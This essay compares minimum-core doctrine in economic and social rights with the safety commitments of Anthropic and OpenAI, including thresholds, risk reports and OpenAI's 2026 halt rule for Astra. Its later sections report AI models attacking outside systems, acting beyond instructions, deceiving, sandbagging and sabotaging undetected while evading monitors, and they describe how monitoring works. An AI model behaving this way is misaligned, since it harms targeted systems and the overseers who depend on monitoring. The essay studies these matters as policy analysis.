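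Young also considers defining the core as whatever states already agree on, or as a set of duties rather than goods. A core based on agreement has legitimacy, but it may contain very little. With a list of duties, governments know what to do, but someone still has to justify choosing those duties over others. She suggests relying less on a single concept. Benchmarks and indicators could take over much of the supervision, and a closer analysis of who caused a deprivation and who is responsible for it could help settle what each party owes.

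David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, defends the core in *Poverty and Fundamental Rights* (2007), which O'Regan cited but declined to follow. He argues that the state should put people's interest in being free from threats to their survival ahead of their wider interest in having the means to pursue their own purposes, because the first is more urgent. He also argues that a court cannot judge whether a government's steps are reasonable without some idea of what the right requires. Grootboom supports this second argument. Yacoob found the housing programme unreasonable because it ignored people in desperate need, and he could hardly have identified those people without some standard of need.

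In *Minimum Core Obligations*, a report for the World Bank, the philosopher John Tasioulas instead defines the core as the duties under these rights that every state must fulfil immediately and in full. These need not be the most important duties or the ones that courts should enforce. This definition is close to what a fixed minimum duty means in AI policy. Under it, if some states cannot supply safe water to everyone now, doing so is not a core duty, however urgent the need. A duty not to discriminate between villages would qualify much more easily.

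Bilchitz and Tasioulas disagree mainly about whether urgency or immediacy defines the core. A core defined by urgency will include things that poor states cannot yet deliver, while one defined by immediacy will be easier to insist on but may leave out much of what keeps people alive.

### Is the core too vague, too low or too expensive?

The South African judgments are the best evidence that the core is indeterminate, since two courts set different minimums for the same district, 50 litres and 42. But some cases are clear even when courts disagree about the exact line. The 10 litres available to each person on Mazibuko's plot was below both courts' figures and the 25 litres in the regulation. The city complied only because the regulation offered a household figure as an alternative. Bilchitz also replies persuasively to Grootboom that a general standard, such as protection from the weather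 with access to water and a toilet, can stay the same while the means of meeting it differ between a city and a farm. A standard of reasonableness is also hardly more precise than a minimum.

The worry that a minimum becomes a ceiling has better support. O'Regan thought that claimants who accepted an official minimum would usually struggle to show that a policy based on it was unreasonable. A fixed figure can also lose value if nobody updates it, as happened with the asylum seekers' benefits. In principle, the progressive part of the right addresses this objection because it still applies above the minimum. O'Regan doubted that supplying only the minimum would automatically be reasonable for a city that could easily afford more, but she left the question open. The German duty to keep updating the benefit addresses the objection more firmly, although the asylum seekers waited nearly two decades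 for a court to apply it.

The remaining objection is that one core for every country ignores what each can afford. One reply is to let the core vary. Young cites Craig Scott and Philip Alston, who distinguished an absolute core, common to all states, from a relative core that would demand considerably more of Canada than of Mali. She also cites Fons Coomans, who objected that a core that depends on the country would undermine the concept. Coomans seems right about a relative core on its own, because it is really a scaled duty. Scott and Alston's version is less vulnerable to his objection because it keeps an absolute core as well. The Committee's 1990 test offers another reply. It keeps one standard for every country but excuses states that prove they cannot meet it, which can leave people in the poorest states less protected.

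### Scoring a country against its means

Monitors face the same problem of capacity without having to decide a lawsuit. The Social and Economic Rights Fulfilment Index, which Sakiko Fukuda-Parr, Terra Lawson-Remer and Susan Randolph developed, compares each country's results with the best that any country has achieved at a similar level of income. Those best results form a curve, the "achievement possibilities frontier", which rises with income. In its basic form, the score for each indicator is:

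score = 100 × (actual result − lowest value on the scale) ÷ (frontier result − lowest value on the scale)

Suppose that 62% of a country's people have clean water, the best result at its income is 90%, and the scale starts at 20%. The country scores 100 × (62 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 60. Because the score is relative to income, if the country grows richer and the best result at its new income is 97%, its score falls to about 55 even though nobody has lost access to clean water.

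This expresses resource scaling in numbers, which makes "maximum available resources" much easier to discuss. A government that blames poverty has to explain why others did better with the same income. However, the best performer sets the frontier, so if every poor country neglects sanitation, they will all look better than they should. National averages can also hide a minority that the state has left out.

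The index also doesn't measure a minimum core. If 62% were the best result at its income level, our imaginary country would score 100 even though more than a third of its people lacked clean water. To detect that shortfall, a monitor would also need the share of people below a fixed standard. The two measures could rank countries in opposite orders. A poor country doing all it can might still have many people below the standard, while a rich country might have only a few but be neglecting them.

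### When courts could enforce a minimum

Claimants did best when someone other than the judges had already decided what the minimum should include. In Germany, parliament had chosen both an amount and a method for calculating it. In the nevirapine case, the government had selected the drug, and the judges extended its use to places that could already administer it. Claimants who asked the judges to set the minimum, whether basic shelter or 50 litres of water, lost in South Africa's Constitutional Court.

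The state's ability to deliver also mattered. It is easy to provide a free drug at a hospital with trained counsellors, or a monthly payment in a rich country with a working benefits system, but not housing for hundreds of thousands of families. The German success is hard to interpret because Germany had good data, a constitutional right without an express resource limit, and plenty of money. A comparison of two countries is not enough to tell which of these a poorer state could do without.

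Enforcement also depended on judges having information they could check. The German duty to disclose calculations let judges find errors without setting welfare rates themselves. Johannesburg's detailed evidence let O'Regan examine a policy that she would not rewrite. A government can defeat this kind of review by keeping no figures or keeping them secret, unless the law counts the failure to disclose against it, as German law does.

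The remedies also differed in how much they relied on the government's goodwill. The German judges gave parliament until 31 December 2010 to replace the benefit rules. Until then, people with unavoidable, recurring special needs could claim extra money directly under the constitution. The South African judges ordered immediate access to nevirapine where facilities existed, but declined to supervise the government because it had always obeyed their orders. In Grootboom, they set no deadline for the new housing relief and left the Human Rights Commission to report on progress.

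## Which of Anthropic's commitments are fixed, and which depend on capability?

Most of Anthropic's unconditional promises require it to publish its reasoning about risk at regular intervals, but the company keeps wide discretion over what to do about that risk. The promises resemble the German parliament's duty to show how it had calculated a minimum income, which allowed judges to check the figure. They are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

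### What Anthropic plans and what it only recommends

The policy centres on a table of four capability thresholds. For each threshold, the table sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It uses the recommendations to guide its planning and its advice to governments, and has made a few promises about them that depend on what its competitors do.

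The third column mostly lists arguments that developers should make instead of particular safeguards. At each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that its models will not lead to a certain kind of catastrophe. Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls, but Anthropic decided such lists were too rigid for capabilities that nobody has built yet. It acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it would like outside bodies to decide. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, judge the company's own arguments.

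Anthropic has promised more about the protections a released model must have, at least where weapons are concerned, than about whether it may release a model. On release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was nearly right when he concluded from version 3.0, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases".

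### Chemical and biological weapons

The lower of the two weapons thresholds is the common one about helping people with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic already treats its most powerful models as having this ability. It promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 safeguards, which it switched on in May 2025. These include classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers), which must be at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic deployed. They also include controls on which trusted users can bypass the filters, continual testing for ways around them, and measures against theft of the weights. Anthropic may change the details of these safeguards as long as it doesn't weaken them.

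Anthropic recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. Anthropic promises that its protections will not get weaker, but not that they will keep stopping people who get better at evading them.

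This is the main promise in the policy that is both substantive and firm. It is part of a hazard-scaled duty, since it applies only to dangerous models. But it now works as a fixed minimum for Anthropic's leading models, because they have already crossed the threshold and the promise has no exception for cost or for rivals being careless.

Anthropic has also had a serious lapse in its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. According to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months and Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. The company disclosed it in August and retroactively raised its February rating of this risk, though to no higher than "low". Contractors are a smaller group than the public and easier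 to trace, so the danger was probably limited. But the protection was not robust while the classifiers were off, and Anthropic had not chosen to exempt the contractors. The public found out because Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy lapses in its safeguards.

The higher weapons threshold concerns novel weapons whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it when a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred or so. Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon. It also promises to identify the most worrying routes and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

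Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is much more demanding than its own promise. It calls for protection that would make even well-funded and well-staffed attackers unlikely to bypass the filters reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about the fourth level on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic noted that RAND considers the fifth level, meant to withstand the most capable attackers' top-priority operations, "currently not possible". From one weapons threshold to the next, Anthropic's own promise mainly becomes broader, while the recommended protection also has to get stronger.

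### Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. This threshold applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets. The systems must also have enough autonomy and capacity for deception that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the problem to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

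For this kind of sabotage, Anthropic promises only disclosure. Its Risk Reports, which are regular public assessments of its models, will describe what the models can do, how they tend to behave, how Anthropic monitors them and how much risk remains. The recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, a developer might argue that its models are not capable enough. Later, it would probably need to restrict and monitor what the models do internally, and show that they have no tendency to deceive.

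As an example of a strong argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides its case into eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" in the February report to "low" in August. Under the company plan, Anthropic must publish and explain a worse rating, but is not automatically required to add any new safeguard.

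### Automated research: ninefold or 81-fold?

The threshold for automated research and development is the hardest to measure. Anthropic eventually wants it to cover fields such as energy and weapons, but for now assesses only AI research. The threshold is met either if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if the rate at which AI capabilities improve doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

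"Double the rate of progress" means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold effective scale-up

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81-fold effective scale-up in one year

The answer is 81, not 18, because each year's gains multiply the previous year's. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, since doubling the input does not always double progress.

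The new rate must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Additional staff or chips should not explain the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that steady progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. The threshold would not be met, even though the tools would have doubled the rate by fitting two threefold increases into one year (3 × 3 = 9).

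The company came very close to this threshold in its August report, which put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR had access to the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. If the baseline is ninefold progress in a year, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold progress, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so deciding whether a developer has crossed the threshold is partly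 a matter of judgement.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a filing to the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. Counting expectations makes sense because capability trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, and the filing does not identify the future models.

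Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on securing its models against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from people or models, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
- find ways around its own safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them
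- report on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party

These plans are substantive, but the industry recommendations again go further. Under them, a developer should be able to argue that neither attackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders could use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Its controls on insiders should also cover its chief executive. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks, but makes no guarantee about how safe AI this advanced will be.

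### The duties that apply whatever a model can do

Most of the remaining duties concern who must know about a risk and who must approve a decision. Several apply regardless of capability, and others depend on a particular danger or argument. The trust in the table is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

| Duty | When it applies | Kind |
|---|---|---|
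| Publish a Risk Report | Every three to six months | Fixed |
| Analyse an individual model between reports | When a new public model is significantly more capable, or an internal one significantly riskier, than those already analysed | Hazard-scaled |
| Get explicit approval from the board and the trust | When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead | Depends on the argument Anthropic uses |
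| Obtain a full external review | When a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold | Hazard-scaled, with a second condition |
| Let staff report breaches anonymously and protect them from retaliation | Always | Fixed |
| Hire an outside party to check compliance with procedure | About once a year | Fixed |

A Risk Report must cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones. For each type of threat, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The first two reports came out in February and August 2026, just within the six-month limit. Mowshowitz had doubted the reports' value but changed his mind, writing in his review of the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company had revealed a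 lot it did not have to, some of it alarming.

Anthropic's duty to report its safeguards is stronger than its duty to keep them. It must either keep using any safeguard it describes in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes. It also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Outside the weapons protections, Anthropic can therefore drop a safeguard and still comply if it makes that attempt and discloses the change.

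Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any plans that depend on it. The board and the trust must also approve if the two executives concede that the industry's absolute risk is high but rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to it. The company must then publish what it knows about its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the marginal-risk argument harder to use but don't rule it out.

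A report requires external review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. It is unclear from the November filing whether the review requirement now applies, because the policy ties it to a model that crosses the threshold, whereas Anthropic's finding was about its rate of progress.

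Anthropic has arranged reviews before it had to. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR was evidently free to disagree with Anthropic, but it could not always publish its evidence. In a wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of the basis for that study's conclusions.

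Employees provide another check. Anthropic must share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them. Before July 2026, it had to share the reports with all staff with regular clearance. Staff can choose who receives a complaint, and the board gets an update every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. The yearly outside check covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so the company could pass even if its report, though complete and on time, described a dangerous model.

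### The Roadmap as a set of progressive targets

Anthropic also has a fixed duty to maintain and report on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. It has no fixed duty to meet those goals, since it calls them "public goals" and not "hard commitments". It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it. This is a weak form of non-retrogression that applies to promised improvements instead of existing protections.

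Anthropic logs every change to the Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording, so readers can compare the two.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects started |
| Inventory and costing for a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", after a delay |
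| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met, as logged on 8 July |
| Training oversight and alignment assessments | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
| Find ways around safeguards better than paid outsiders | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvement of security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

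Anthropic's clearest success was on its goal of searching for ways around its safeguards. It compared an automated system with the people it paid to attack its biological weapons classifiers, using eight questions and three generations of classifier. Across the 24 combinations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. This goal set a demanding standard and a test that Anthropic could have failed. Several other goals were easier to meet because they asked only for a report, a set of proposals or a start on some projects.

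Anthropic postponed the work on a secure research environment ten days before it was due. It said it had moved the resources to broader security improvements that would do more good. If that was right, the change was sensible. Anthropic later said it had built prototypes and an inventory but had not focused on the matching physical security.

The alignment goal is more troubling. Anthropic conceded in October that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also begun checking samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, its published statement of how its models should behave, but stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a reasonable ground for ending routine checks, but it does not explain the shortfall in testing. The company retired the goal 18 days after its target date without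 setting a new one for alignment, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals work best. Outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped the goal because the goal was poor or because it had failed to reach it.

Anthropic had thought it might reach the automated-research threshold as soon as early 2027, and expected to have accomplished most of its Roadmap goals by then. It declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, seven weeks before the Roadmap's target date for "eyes on everything" and almost eight months before the one for broader security. The company plan lists these safeguards without deadlines and does not require Anthropic to stop and wait until they are ready. The Roadmap's dates are not binding.

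Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral". They include giving independent evaluators access much like an employee's, which the policy does not require. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks it should, but the company plan for this threshold did not require this pause and sets no conditions for ending it.

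## Which of OpenAI's commitments are fixed, and did the strictest one hold in 2026?

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the higher of two danger levels until the company has specified what adequate safeguards would be. Anthropic's plans for itself contain no equivalent rule. The rule first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level. OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra, continued the rest, and released the model within four weeks.

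Version 2 still seems to be in force. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that Version 2 "remains the foundation" of its approach, alongside a new document on legal compliance. By 18 August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. But no new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

### Which dangers have thresholds

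The framework covers only severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a type of capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. It is plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to the harm.
2. It is measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
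3. It is severe, in the sense above.
4. It is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. It is instantaneous or irremediable, so people either feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to head it off.

OpenAI judges that three types of capability meet all five criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion from the list in this version. Five others are "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. They include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people in charge.

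Under the second criterion, a danger that nobody can measure well gets no threshold, however serious it may be. Deception was one of the problems that led OpenAI to shelve a model in September 2026.

### What High and Critical trigger

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing risks, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

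| Category | High | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training in creating a known threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before public release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
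| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

At High, OpenAI may finish building a model but may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, because a model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous even inside the company. Someone could steal it, or it could act on its own.

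To check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses requests and has the best available tools. It decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold. It can then order slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI bases the final decision on all the evidence, not just the scores. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways of getting results from it.

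The requirements at High are more definite for security than for misuse. OpenAI lists security practices it "will require", including independent audits and staff on call around the clock, but its safeguards against misuse and misalignment are only illustrations. For example, it might judge a filter by how many attacks get past it, but it does not specify how many would be too many. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong soon after version 2 appeared, argued that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critique is right about the central promise, because two reasonable people could disagree about whether the same filter sufficiently minimises the risk. It goes a little far, though, since OpenAI must still test the model, write down its case and submit it for review.

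### The duties that apply at every level

The fixed minimum duties in the framework are mostly procedural. OpenAI must run its automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, whatever it expects them to show. It must publish its results and its reasons for each major release, but it may redact them. It must investigate reports that it has broken its own rules. It must also review the framework at least once a year, though the review need not lead to any changes.

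External testing is not on this list because OpenAI promises it only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI also has no equivalent of Anthropic's duty to publish a Risk Report at least every six months, so the timing of its disclosures depends on its releases.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

An internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI put it.

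Only the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee may demand reports. Changes to the framework go through the same process as other decisions, so the chief executive can approve a weaker version unless the board objects.

It is also somewhat unclear who does the underlying work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, a few weeks before the first Critical finding. OpenAI says the team still exists.

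### The halt rule

OpenAI makes nearly the same commitment at the Critical level for all three categories. It will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

This rule is the closest the framework comes to an absolute duty. Like G42's pause, it is a strict limit within a duty that scales with hazard. The rule itself makes no exception for cost, delay or competition, but a separate provision lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in some cases when a rival has been careless.

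The rule is weakly worded in places. It appears in a column of the framework headed "guidelines", and it does not define "further development", which could mean all work on the model or only work that makes it more capable. OpenAI can also end the halt by specifying a standard, which takes less time than meeting one. A separate sentence partly addresses this by requiring adequate safeguards during development at the Critical level.

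In April 2025, OpenAI had no standard for models with Critical capability. All the sample safeguards and security controls in its framework are for High capability. OpenAI acknowledged this, writing that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Astra, from July to September 2026

The first interruption came before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models other than Astra had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during testing. It then paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its training systems more secure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates this pause to July.

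OpenAI's two-week training pause is poor evidence that it followed its rule to halt at Critical, because in September OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident. The press understandably connected the pause with the rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explained the pause alongside the framework's promise to stop at Critical, and OpenAI itself discussed both in one announcement.

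The rule became relevant on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. Activities that already met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, though the framework itself uses the word "halt".

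On 18 August, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments, and safety research would move first. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, partly to learn how its models behaved before training them further. Some of Astra's training already met the new requirements.

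OpenAI also extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

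This monitoring takes additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run models) that OpenAI monitors. The proportion varies widely between workloads, but few developers have given any figure for the resources a safeguard uses. The compute required also grows with use, so a small developer running a dangerous model would need much less than OpenAI in total, though perhaps a similar share of its computing budget.

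On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra, with new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experiments.

Four days later, on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on that too, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened web browser and took control of the computer running it.

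OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient, and it had some good evidence for this. One test measured whether models would attack nearby security systems when their assigned task was too hard. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

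But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and was less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI said this happened mostly when the model was told to evade monitoring. Even so, monitoring is the safeguard that is supposed to work if the model's alignment fails, and it became less reliable in the first model that OpenAI rated Critical.

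### Did OpenAI keep the rule?

The strictest commitment, the halt, arguably held. It applies when a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI did not make that finding until 1 September. By then it had defined stricter requirements and applied them to Astra. It had also acted for more than three weeks on the possibility that the model was Critical, at considerable expense. On this view, the rule is a backstop for a company that has a Critical model and no standard, and OpenAI had its standard in time. The rule also does not require OpenAI to publish the standard. Some work on Astra had to continue, because nobody could have measured its abilities or tested its safeguards without running it.

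The strictest commitment arguably did not hold, because the framework says "halt" and OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls, letting other training continue. That is a sensible way to manage risk, but it is not the framework's rule. The rule also probably should not wait for a formal finding, because a model's danger depends on what it can do. Astra may well have had Critical abilities on 7 August, and if it did, OpenAI needed a Critical standard that day. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks, which leaves open how many of them existed on 7 August.

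A published Critical standard would have helped to settle this, but OpenAI does not appear to have released one before the large run restarted on 28 August. The nearest thing is the post of 18 August, which gives examples of controls, including stronger isolation and continuous security testing, but does not specify how much would be enough or call them a Critical standard. The post of 1 September, four days after the restart, has a passage on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, but the passage mainly sets two aims: to stop malicious people from using the model for attacks and to contain the model if it acts without authorisation. OpenAI had expected to update the framework itself before it had a Critical model, but it did not. When it announced the Critical finding, its link to the framework still led to the April 2025 version.

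OpenAI probably followed the purpose of the rule more closely than its wording. It postponed the riskiest work and ran the rest under tighter controls than before. But the argument that it broke the rule as written is stronger than the argument that it complied, unless it had finished specifying its standard by the time Astra became Critical. Outsiders cannot check when either happened. Germany's constitutional court dealt with a similar problem by treating parliament's failure to disclose its calculations as a violation in itself. OpenAI's framework has no such provision, so the company benefits from the doubt.

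### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped again a few weeks after the release. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models and, as Condon reported, promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition is vaguer than the halt rule's because it depends on OpenAI's confidence and doesn't mention a standard.

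On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

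This was arguably OpenAI's most costly safety decision of the year, and no capability threshold explains it. The decision fits the framework's general approach, which requires OpenAI to show that a model with High or Critical capabilities is adequately aligned or contained. But the framework doesn't specify how aligned a model must be. If OpenAI had judged GPT-6.1 Astra just good enough, it would have been hard to prove that the company had broken a commitment.

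Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be making it. The events of August support his objection. OpenAI wrote the rule, and it also decided when Astra had become Critical, what counted as an adequate safeguard and when to resume training.

OpenAI has since moved towards a duty that would depend less on thresholds. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, an OpenAI paper also dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be a fixed minimum duty, whatever the model had scored on tests of dangerous capabilities. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework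 to put the practice into rules.

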